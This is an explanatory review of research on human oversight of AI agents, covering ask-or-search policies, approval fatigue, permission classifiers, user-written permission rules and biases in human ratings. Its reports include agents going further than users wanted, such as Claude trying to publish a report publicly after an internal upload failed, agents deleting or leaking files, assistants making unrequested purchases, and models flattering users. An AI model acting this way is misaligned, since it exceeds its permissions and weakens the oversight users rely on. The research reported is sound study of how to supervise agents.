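In this model, an agent with other work to do may have more reason to ask early, because it can work while it waits, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In one numerical example, adding one unit of other work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, under the best policy in each case. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

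Which question a person should answer first depends on all the tasks that are waiting. Suppose two agents each need a detail from a manager. Agent A's task is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that old records contain the detail it needs. Agent B's task is less urgent, and the chance that the records contain its detail is only 10%. The manager should answer A first, though the advantage is under 1%. If a third agent is also waiting for a detail that only the manager knows, the manager should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free to help the third agent.

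Finding the best policy exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates the cost of each task as if it had the person to itself. For every pair of tasks, it then adds a price for sharing the person:

price = cost of the pair with one shared person − cost of each task with its own person

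Suppose two agents can do nothing until the manager answers them. Each period of delay costs 4 for the first task and 1 for the second, and the manager is available half the time. Answering the first agent's question makes the second agent wait two extra periods on average, so the price of that question is 2. In each period, the policy chooses the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest estimated total cost. These prices lead agents to search more and ask less when the manager is in demand.

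In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the pairwise policy's average cost was only 0.07% above the lowest possible. Wang and colleagues compared it with the Always Ask rule, under which agents never search and submit the most urgent question whenever none is waiting. Always Ask's average cost was 30.9% above the optimum. The gap was 6.3% when the person was always available and 60.1% when the person was available a quarter of the time. The pairwise policy's cost was 18.2% lower than Always Ask's on average, and 59% lower in simulations with 48 tasks.

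In another experiment, real LLM agents followed the policies while comparing suppliers' quotes and asking a scripted human for a missing delivery deadline. The agents made every choice correctly under all the policies, so only the costs differed. When the human was always available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy saved nothing compared with Always Ask. When the human was available a quarter of the time and searches were cheap, it saved 27.2%. Each setting had only ten sets of four tasks.

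The model leaves out guessing, so it covers only the choice between asking and searching. In the model, an agent that is 95% sure of a deadline still has to search for it or ask, even if a mistake would be easy to fix. Wang and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct, but a person working through a long queue is more likely to make mistakes.

### Two systems that ask sparingly

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system in which a user and a team of agents agree on a plan. The agents then work alone and ask for help if they get stuck. Without a user, the system solved 30.3% of 162 GAIA tasks with GPT-4o. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task, it solved 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each of those.

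The simulated user contributed more than the 10% figure suggests. It also commented on the agents' plans before they started, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks (about 29), when the agents had not produced one. The paper doesn't report how many of those answers were right, so they could account for much of the total gain of about 35 tasks.

Twelve real people also tried the system for an hour each, supervising three tasks at once. They often edited the plans to add their preferences, and most complained that the system was slow. Only five said they would like to use it frequently. The study didn't measure whether their help improved the results.

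*Requesting Expert Reasoning* has stronger evidence because the help came from real people. Ten experienced Minecraft players each helped an agent with 15 crafting tasks in the game. When the agent got stuck, a language model questioned the player and turned the replies into a new plan. The researchers had trained the model for this purpose on ordinary question answering rather than on Minecraft. In a comparison version, players just read the agent's log and gave advice.

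| Hard tasks | Success (%) | Human time per task (seconds) | Human share of total time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Player reads the log and advises | 68 | 310.1 | 20.5 |
| Trained model questions the player | 82 | 79.4 | 6.3 |

Each additional success took about 110 seconds of human time with the trained model, compared with about 535 seconds when players read the log (human time divided by the gain in success). The benefit was smaller on medium tasks, where success rose from 64% to 96%, but players spent only 32.7 seconds per task. The easy tasks needed no help. The trained model both asked the questions and wrote the new plan, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from better questions.

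The players were also there to help, and timing started only when a player began to read the request. Someone who has to notice the question and interrupt other work would lose more than 79 seconds. Even at five minutes per task, asking would take only about seven minutes of human time per additional success.

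## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

The Minecraft players gave ideas to an agent that was stuck. With an approval request, the agent has already chosen an action, and the person only has to say yes or no. Coding agents make many such requests because a wrong command can delete files or publish private data. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. One long task can produce hundreds of requests, most of them probably harmless, and the reviewer may pay less attention as they accumulate, a problem called approval fatigue.

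### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", a setting in which a second model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to.

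The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The published counts of disagreements are enough to calculate the remaining figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A system that stopped a command whenever either a tester or the classifier objected would have caught 943 (89.6%). That is 76 points more than the testers caught alone (augmentation), but only 0.6 points more than the classifier caught alone (synergy).

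The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, where a second check was needed. They refused 15% of the commands that it blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 that it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether the timing was random, so the testers with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start.

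### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results a week before making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The testers were not working on their own code and lost nothing by approving a dangerous command. A developer has more reason to stop a command that would delete her own database. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the classifier would have stopped safe ones. A reviewer's net effect depends on how often it stops each kind.

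Anthropic also notes that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported 93% in March. Neither number shows inattention by itself. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who reads everything and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, while one who never looks will approve 100%. Telling these reviewers apart requires planting a dangerous command, as this experiment did.

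The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages, a quick filter that errs towards blocking and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. Together they blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but they missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A real user knows what they agreed to, whereas the testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs and had much less information, so their six catches may understate how many an attentive owner would catch.

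Evidence from ordinary use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

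Auto mode also changes which actions a person sees. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. The user therefore sees some of the actions the classifier blocked but is not asked about the ones it wrongly allowed. The 89.6% figure comes from a different setup, in which a person still reviews every action. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on.

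### How developers say they handle requests

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees blamed familiar prompts, deadlines and the large number of requests. One said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

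Their attention was low overall but varied with the situation. In the survey, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they did not expect. People said they were less careful when the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what it can damage. These habits are self-reported, and people probably overstate how careful they are. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous.

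Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful than others when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance. A deleted file or an exposed password may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code can't make up for a careless approval.

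Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review the agents' requests for approval less closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused the gap, but it gives little reason to think that warning people about incidents makes them more careful.

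Records of actual reviews show a similar drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public projects over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

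Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation, because a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code and comment on it. But the agents also received updates during 2025, and better code would get more approvals and need fewer comments. Without a measure of code quality, we can't tell from the records whether the reviewers grew tired or the agents improved.

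### One plan or a hundred commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests.

There are several possible reasons, though Anthropic did not test any of them. Users usually see a plan before the work starts, while the goal is still fresh in their minds, whereas requests to run commands keep interrupting them after they have moved on to something else. The agent writes the plan in ordinary language, so users can compare it directly with what they wanted, but with a command they first have to work out what it would do. Rejecting a plan is also easy, since there is nothing to undo and the agent can write another, while refusing a command holds up a half-finished job. And because one decision about a plan affects many later steps, a minute of thought is more useful there than on one command in a hundred.

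The 39% shows that people push back on plans, but not whether they choose the right ones to reject. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and plans may deserve rejection more often than commands do. In the Plan-Then-Execute experiment, most people who could only read the plans trusted the flawed ones.

A plan also can't show what an agent will do when something unexpected happens. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, but the classifier stopped it. A user who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no warning of this, so approving plans can't fully replace checking actions.

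Commands can be hard to judge even for users who read every one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents deleting, corrupting or leaking files, or being able to do so. The user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. People tend to post about disasters that happened rather than ones that were prevented, so the reports don't show how often prompts prevent harm.

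Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the user review effects instead of commands. The agent works without stopping, while YoloFS holds its file changes in a separate area. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and accepts or discards the result. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes, but would have to notice the damage first.

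Reviewing an agent's actions at the end works only for those that can be undone. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce the number of requests is to let people set a rule once, such as "never delete anything". In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

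One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight required actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

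| | Approve every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Overreach approved when the system asked (%) | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules (seconds) | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

The people who wrote rules were the least protected from overreach. After statistical adjustment, their group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, with a plausible range from 8.1 to 32.1. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic review group, but that gap was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in two of the groups, and completion was also high in the third. The rules group included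 19 people who were recruited later and not randomly assigned, but excluding them widened the gap with the group that approved every action to 25.0 points.

The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 cases of overreach the group faced, the "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133.

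If these participants had refused requests as often as the people who judged every action, their group would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than case-by-case approval did. Their protection was therefore weaker because they approved more of the requests they saw. Some of this difference in approval rates may reflect selection, since the people who most disliked a type of action could ban it beforehand and never see a request. But the 39.6% already includes everything the bans stopped, so selection can't explain the overall gap.

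People who had written rules may have approved more because they felt that a request had already passed one check, but Yan did not test this. They also didn't notice that they were approving more, since people in all three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control.

Choosing a sensible rule in advance can also be hard. Three of the four categories contained both required actions and overreach, so a "never" rule could block something useful, and such rules did stop 11 required actions. In the fourth category, access to private information, both actions were overreach, so a ban would not have blocked anything required. Even there, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", since they didn't know which actions would come up.

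Yan suggests that a system could learn narrower rules from people's decisions. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow future messages to that person automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because their interviewees often clicked "allow" out of habit or hurry. Under Yan's proposal, the user would have to confirm the new rule, but this helps only if the user reads that request more carefully than the earlier ones.

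### Why one group refused far more than the other

People in Yan's experiment who judged every action refused 60% of the actions that overreached, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands. The actions in Yan's experiment were milder, and some people may have welcomed them. For example, 88% approved when the assistant proposed calling the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the refusal rate was 68%.

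Several differences between the two experiments probably affected their results. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the amount, the recipient or the data involved, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", while Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants soon had reason to expect more, whereas each of Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. The typical session in Yan's study lasted about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue.

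The participants also had different roles. Yan told them to make decisions as though supervising a new assistant, and had just asked them whether an assistant should do things like buy extras or read private messages without being told to. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, and they had to answer the permission prompts to continue their work. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most.

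The November flight demonstration was closer to Yan's conditions because it had a single approval request, which showed the exact booking and price. Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a traveller would notice a wrong date before paying. It is more relevant to somebody supervising a coding agent all afternoon.

### How many requests can one reviewer handle?

If attention runs out, a system that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple model. A program, called a guard, scores each action for risk, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the others to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges the nth request correctly is

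reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two points with each further request, to 80% at the 35th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through if the guard lets it run without review or if a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second.

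Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. If the reviewer sees all 100, the formula gives an average error rate of 44%, so about 4.4 dangerous actions get through. If the guard sends the reviewer only 50 requests and lets one dangerous action run, the reviewer's average error rate falls to 13%. The reviewer then approves about 1.2 of the other nine dangerous actions, which brings the total to 2.2, half as many. But if the guard let four dangerous actions run, the total would be 4.8, slightly more than if the reviewer had seen everything.

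Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be difficult, and found what share of requests let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send (%) | Danger let through at that share (%) | Danger let through when sending everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 56 | 69 |
| 25 | 64 | 42 | 57 |
| 50 | 72 | 22 | 39 |

Even at its best, the system sent about two thirds of the actions to the reviewer, because the guard judged such difficult cases poorly.

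This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan makes clear. No human reviewers took part. The formula simulated reviewer fatigue, and Turan used three AI personas to test whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky. The personas agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. A study of real reviewers would have to measure both the fatigue curve and the disagreement.

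Anthropic's experiment offers a rough check on the curve. Its testers started far below the perfect reliability that Turan assumes. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. This reviewer would catch about 1.1 of the ten dangerous commands if shown all 100 requests in the example, and about 1.5 if shown only 50 requests that included nine of the dangerous ones. Asking less often still helps, but more than eight dangerous commands get through either way. For a reviewer like this, making each request easier to judge would probably help more than sending fewer requests.

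## What do people's ratings measure, and what do they cost?

A traveller who presses "pay" approves one booking. If she later gives the trip four stars, the developer may use her rating to compare two versions of the planner or to train the next one. Either way, the developer treats the rating as a measure of quality, though it also depends on her tastes, how carefully she looked, and habits of judgement that most people share.

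### Noise, disagreement and shared bias

A simple model splits a rating into four parts:

rating = quality + shared bias + personal taste + noise

Noise is random error, such as misreading an arrival time, that the same person might not repeat tomorrow. Differences in taste are real disagreements, since one traveller hates early starts and another doesn't mind them. A shared bias pushes most people's ratings in the same direction, as when a polished description makes an itinerary with an unworkable connection look good.

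If ratings typically have a random error of one star, averaging 25 independent ratings reduces that error to about a fifth of a star (1/√25). A shared bias of half a star stays the same however many people rate the trip. Averaging also combines people's different tastes into one number, which hides their disagreement.

Votes between two itineraries work similarly. In the first row of the table, each rater picks the worse itinerary by mistake 30% of the time. In the second, 60% of travellers prefer a cheap itinerary and 40% prefer a nonstop one. In the third, a polished description fools 70% of people.

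| | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: chance that the better itinerary wins | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Disagreement: chance that the cheap itinerary wins | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| Shared bias: chance that the better itinerary wins | 30% | 16% | 2% |

With 25 raters, noise hardly affects the result. The panel also picks the cheap itinerary more reliably, although two in five travellers would still prefer the other one. If the raters share a bias, the larger panel is almost certain to be wrong.

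Real ratings mix all three. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, 475 people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. If the mistakes had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, which means many raters must have misjudged the same sentences.

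A developer can estimate noise by asking the same person to rate the same item again a week later. If ratings from different people vary more than one person's repeat ratings do, the people probably disagree. Shared bias is harder to find because the raters agree with one another, so the developer needs an outside standard, such as an expert who checks the facts.

### Confident answers and agreeable answers

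*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how accurate people think it is. The researchers instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without telling the crowdworkers who judged the answers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

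The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought there were more. Quality ratings also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more assured. The experiment shows that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice, but not that people would choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one.

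The models in that study are long out of date, but presentation still mattered in the 2025 experiments. Jain and colleagues varied what an AI fact-checker showed raters, rather than its tone, on 280 sentences it was unsure about. Where the AI was wrong, unaided raters were right 61.5% of the time. Seeing its verdict and reasoning together made them significantly less accurate, and did more harm than any other display. Seeing only its search results and quotations from web pages did not lower their accuracy (64.0%). Where the AI was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, while the verdict and reasoning together raised it to about 85%, the largest gain from any display.

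People may also reward sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

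Sharma and colleagues then asked five crowdworkers to choose between two answers to each of 266 misconceptions. One answer agreed persuasively with the misconception, and the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They were not allowed to look anything up. Because the misconceptions were somebody else's, flattery can't explain the crowdworkers' errors, and the persuasive answers probably convinced them.

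In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for the same preference in three sets of human judgements. An LLM graded how much each answer endorsed what the user had said. The "gap" in the table is the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

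| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | True factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that much of it is appropriate, since an answer should confirm a true claim. This applies less to Chatbot Arena, where the preference was strongest on invalid claims about morals or relationships. Many of its voters were judging answers to their own questions, so they had a personal reason to like agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use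 the AI again.

The three datasets differ in their raters, instructions and questions, so the table can't show which of these differences made Community Alignment's gap so small. The HH-RLHF row is also not an independent test of people's preferences, because Sharma and colleagues drew their 15,000 pairs from the same dataset.

### Raters who have seen the AI's answer

More time and better pay may not stop the AI from influencing a rater. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions, each with two possible answers, on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers first said how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

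Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second round of the experiment, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Participants' final accuracy was 73% to 74%, and GPT-4's was 75%.

Recchia and colleagues put this down to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The questions may also have been misleading. Ten other people who researched them without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time, although two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and a weaker model, participants who first read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

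Suggestions have an even stronger effect where no answer is clearly right. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied this with 350 annotators (an earlier version reported 410), who made 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, annotators labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid and vaccination in New York, using 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw labels that GPT-4 had proposed, and others saw no suggestions.

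| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured accuracy (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

F1 combines precision and recall for labels, as Ask-F1 does for questions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its score measured how well those labels matched the annotators' labels, and it rose because the annotators had chosen labels closer to GPT-4's. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this.

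The suggestions did not save time, but the extra seconds may be because annotators who saw them also had to rate their helpfulness. Annotators who saw the suggestions also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude from the conversations. Without the suggestions, the annotators found four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccination decision on data, but they found 19 when they had the suggestions.

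The experiment had no independent answer key, so it can't show whether the labels got better or worse. It does show that high agreement between annotators, which researchers often treat as a sign of reliable labels, can mislead. Agreement rose here because everyone had seen the same suggestion, which replaced noise and honest disagreement with something closer to a shared bias. A developer who wants to measure a model should therefore collect the test labels from people who have not seen its answers.

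### Standards that change during grading

Even a person working without suggestions may change their standard as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they partly work out those criteria by grading.

A reviewer's standards can change as she grades. Suppose she at first passes itineraries with 40-minute connections because she hasn't thought about connections. The thirtieth itinerary includes a change of terminal, and from then on she fails any itinerary with a connection under an hour. If she graded the old planner's itineraries first and the new planner's second, the new planner will look worse even if the two are equally good. Mixing the two sets in random order removes that bias, and regrading the first few dozen items makes the ratings more consistent. A developer who writes the criteria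 before anyone has seen an output will probably have to revise them.

Raters also improve with practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people for a later round, individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. This gain was larger than the one from majority voting in the first round, though some of the weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds.

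### Time, money and attention

More detailed feedback takes more effort, which people may not sustain. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Florida, had 136 people check AI-written descriptions of short video clips. Each person had 30 minutes for up to 100 clips and used one of four methods: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, correcting the wrong words, or writing freely.

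Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by marking words. Correcting words and writing freely took the longest. Free writing scored best overall on how many parts of a description the person handled correctly, though the score slightly favoured it because people could earn extra credit by adding accurate details.

People writing freely lost this advantage in the final quarter of the session, when they sped up and the quality of their feedback fell below that of people who marked or corrected words. Marking and correcting stayed steadier, perhaps because both made people look at each word. The participants were mostly young adults earning extra course credit, so paid reviewers might keep up the quality of their feedback for longer, but the whole session took only half an hour.

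The researchers then trained two video models on each kind of feedback and tested whether they could recognise inaccurate descriptions.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, accuracy (%) | Video-LLaVA, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Yes or no | 80 | 65 |
| Marking wrong words | 80 | 57 |
| Correcting wrong words | 84 | 68 |
| Free writing | 90 | 75 |

Most of the gain came from the cheapest method, and marking which words were wrong worked no better than a plain yes or no. But the test used only ten clips, so small differences mean little. The prompt also included a person's feedback on the description, so a model could score well by using that feedback without learning to check a video.

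Shahriari and colleagues also had an LLM expand the short answers into full sentences, to get detailed feedback without asking people to write more. Expanding corrections raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%, but with yes-or-no answers accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, because the LLM had to invent what was wrong. A developer who asks an LLM to explain a traveller's two-star rating also risks getting an invented reason.

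Careful judgements are expensive. Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers $17.50 for each question, or $840 for all 48. At that rate, three independent judgements on each of 1,000 items would cost $52,500. The freelancers were not specialists in the subjects they researched, and lawyers or surgeons would presumably charge more.

Shorter comments cost less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who built a set of test problems called MINT, estimated that a person took 96 seconds to write one comment on a model's attempt, or about $90 per 100 comments at American wages.

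Whether extra ratings are worth the price depends on the kind of error. Using 25 raters instead of five costs five times as much. In the example with noisy votes, this raises the chance of the right result from 84% to 98%. When raters share a bias, however, adding more of them makes the wrong result more likely, and the money would be better spent on giving each rater more evidence or paying an expert to check a sample.

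### When will AI feedback do?

An AI critic is much cheaper than a human one. Wang and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 as the critic for a full run of MINT cost about 7% as much as hiring people. To compare how useful the comments were, they had GPT-3.5 attempt problems in reasoning, coding and simulated household chores, then continue after one comment from either a person or GPT-4. It succeeded 32.7% of the time with human comments and 33.6% with GPT-4's.

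Those figures come from 2023 models and may not hold for other critics. Wang and colleagues tried seven models as critics while GPT-3.5 still did the tasks. Each critic could comment throughout the run.

| Critic | Critic's own success compared with GPT-3.5's (points) | Effect of its comments on GPT-3.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +33.3 | +15.2 |
| Claude Instant 1 | +9.7 | +1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (longer-context version) | +4.1 | −10.4 |
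| CodeLlama-34B | −8.0 | +2.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | −9.7 | −0.5 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | −18.3 | −14.0 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | −19.1 | +3.2 |

Three of the seven critics made GPT-3.5 worse. A critic's skill at the task poorly predicted whether its comments helped, since the weakest problem-solver gave useful comments and a model slightly better than GPT-3.5 made GPT-3.5 much worse. GPT-4's comments on its own work also failed to help, and its success rate fell from 69.5% to 68.8%. Developers therefore have to test a critic on the system it will criticise.

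The same caution applies when an AI labels data instead of writing comments. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from published social science. The data were password-protected, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Its labels were generally good, but their quality varied widely between tasks, even within the same dataset.

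A small set of unaided human labels can show whether an AI is good enough for a particular job. If the AI agrees with the human labels on 90% of 200 items, the true agreement rate is probably between about 86% and 94%. Comparing this rate with how often people agree with each other shows how much of the remaining disagreement is due to AI errors. On a task where two careful people agree only 85% of the time, 90% agreement with a majority vote would be a good result.

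Questions of taste still need people, who, as Jain and colleagues point out, are by definition the more accurate judges of their own preferences.

### Sending only some items to people

A developer doesn't have to choose between people and AI for the whole job. The AI can rate everything and pass the items it is unsure about to people. The change in accuracy, compared with using the AI alone, is

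share of items sent × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Jain and colleagues tried this with their 1,918 sentences. Their AI fact-checker rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable ratings that agreed with the most common one. Over all the sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, well above the people's 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people 71.3%. Sending those 280 to people gives

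280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

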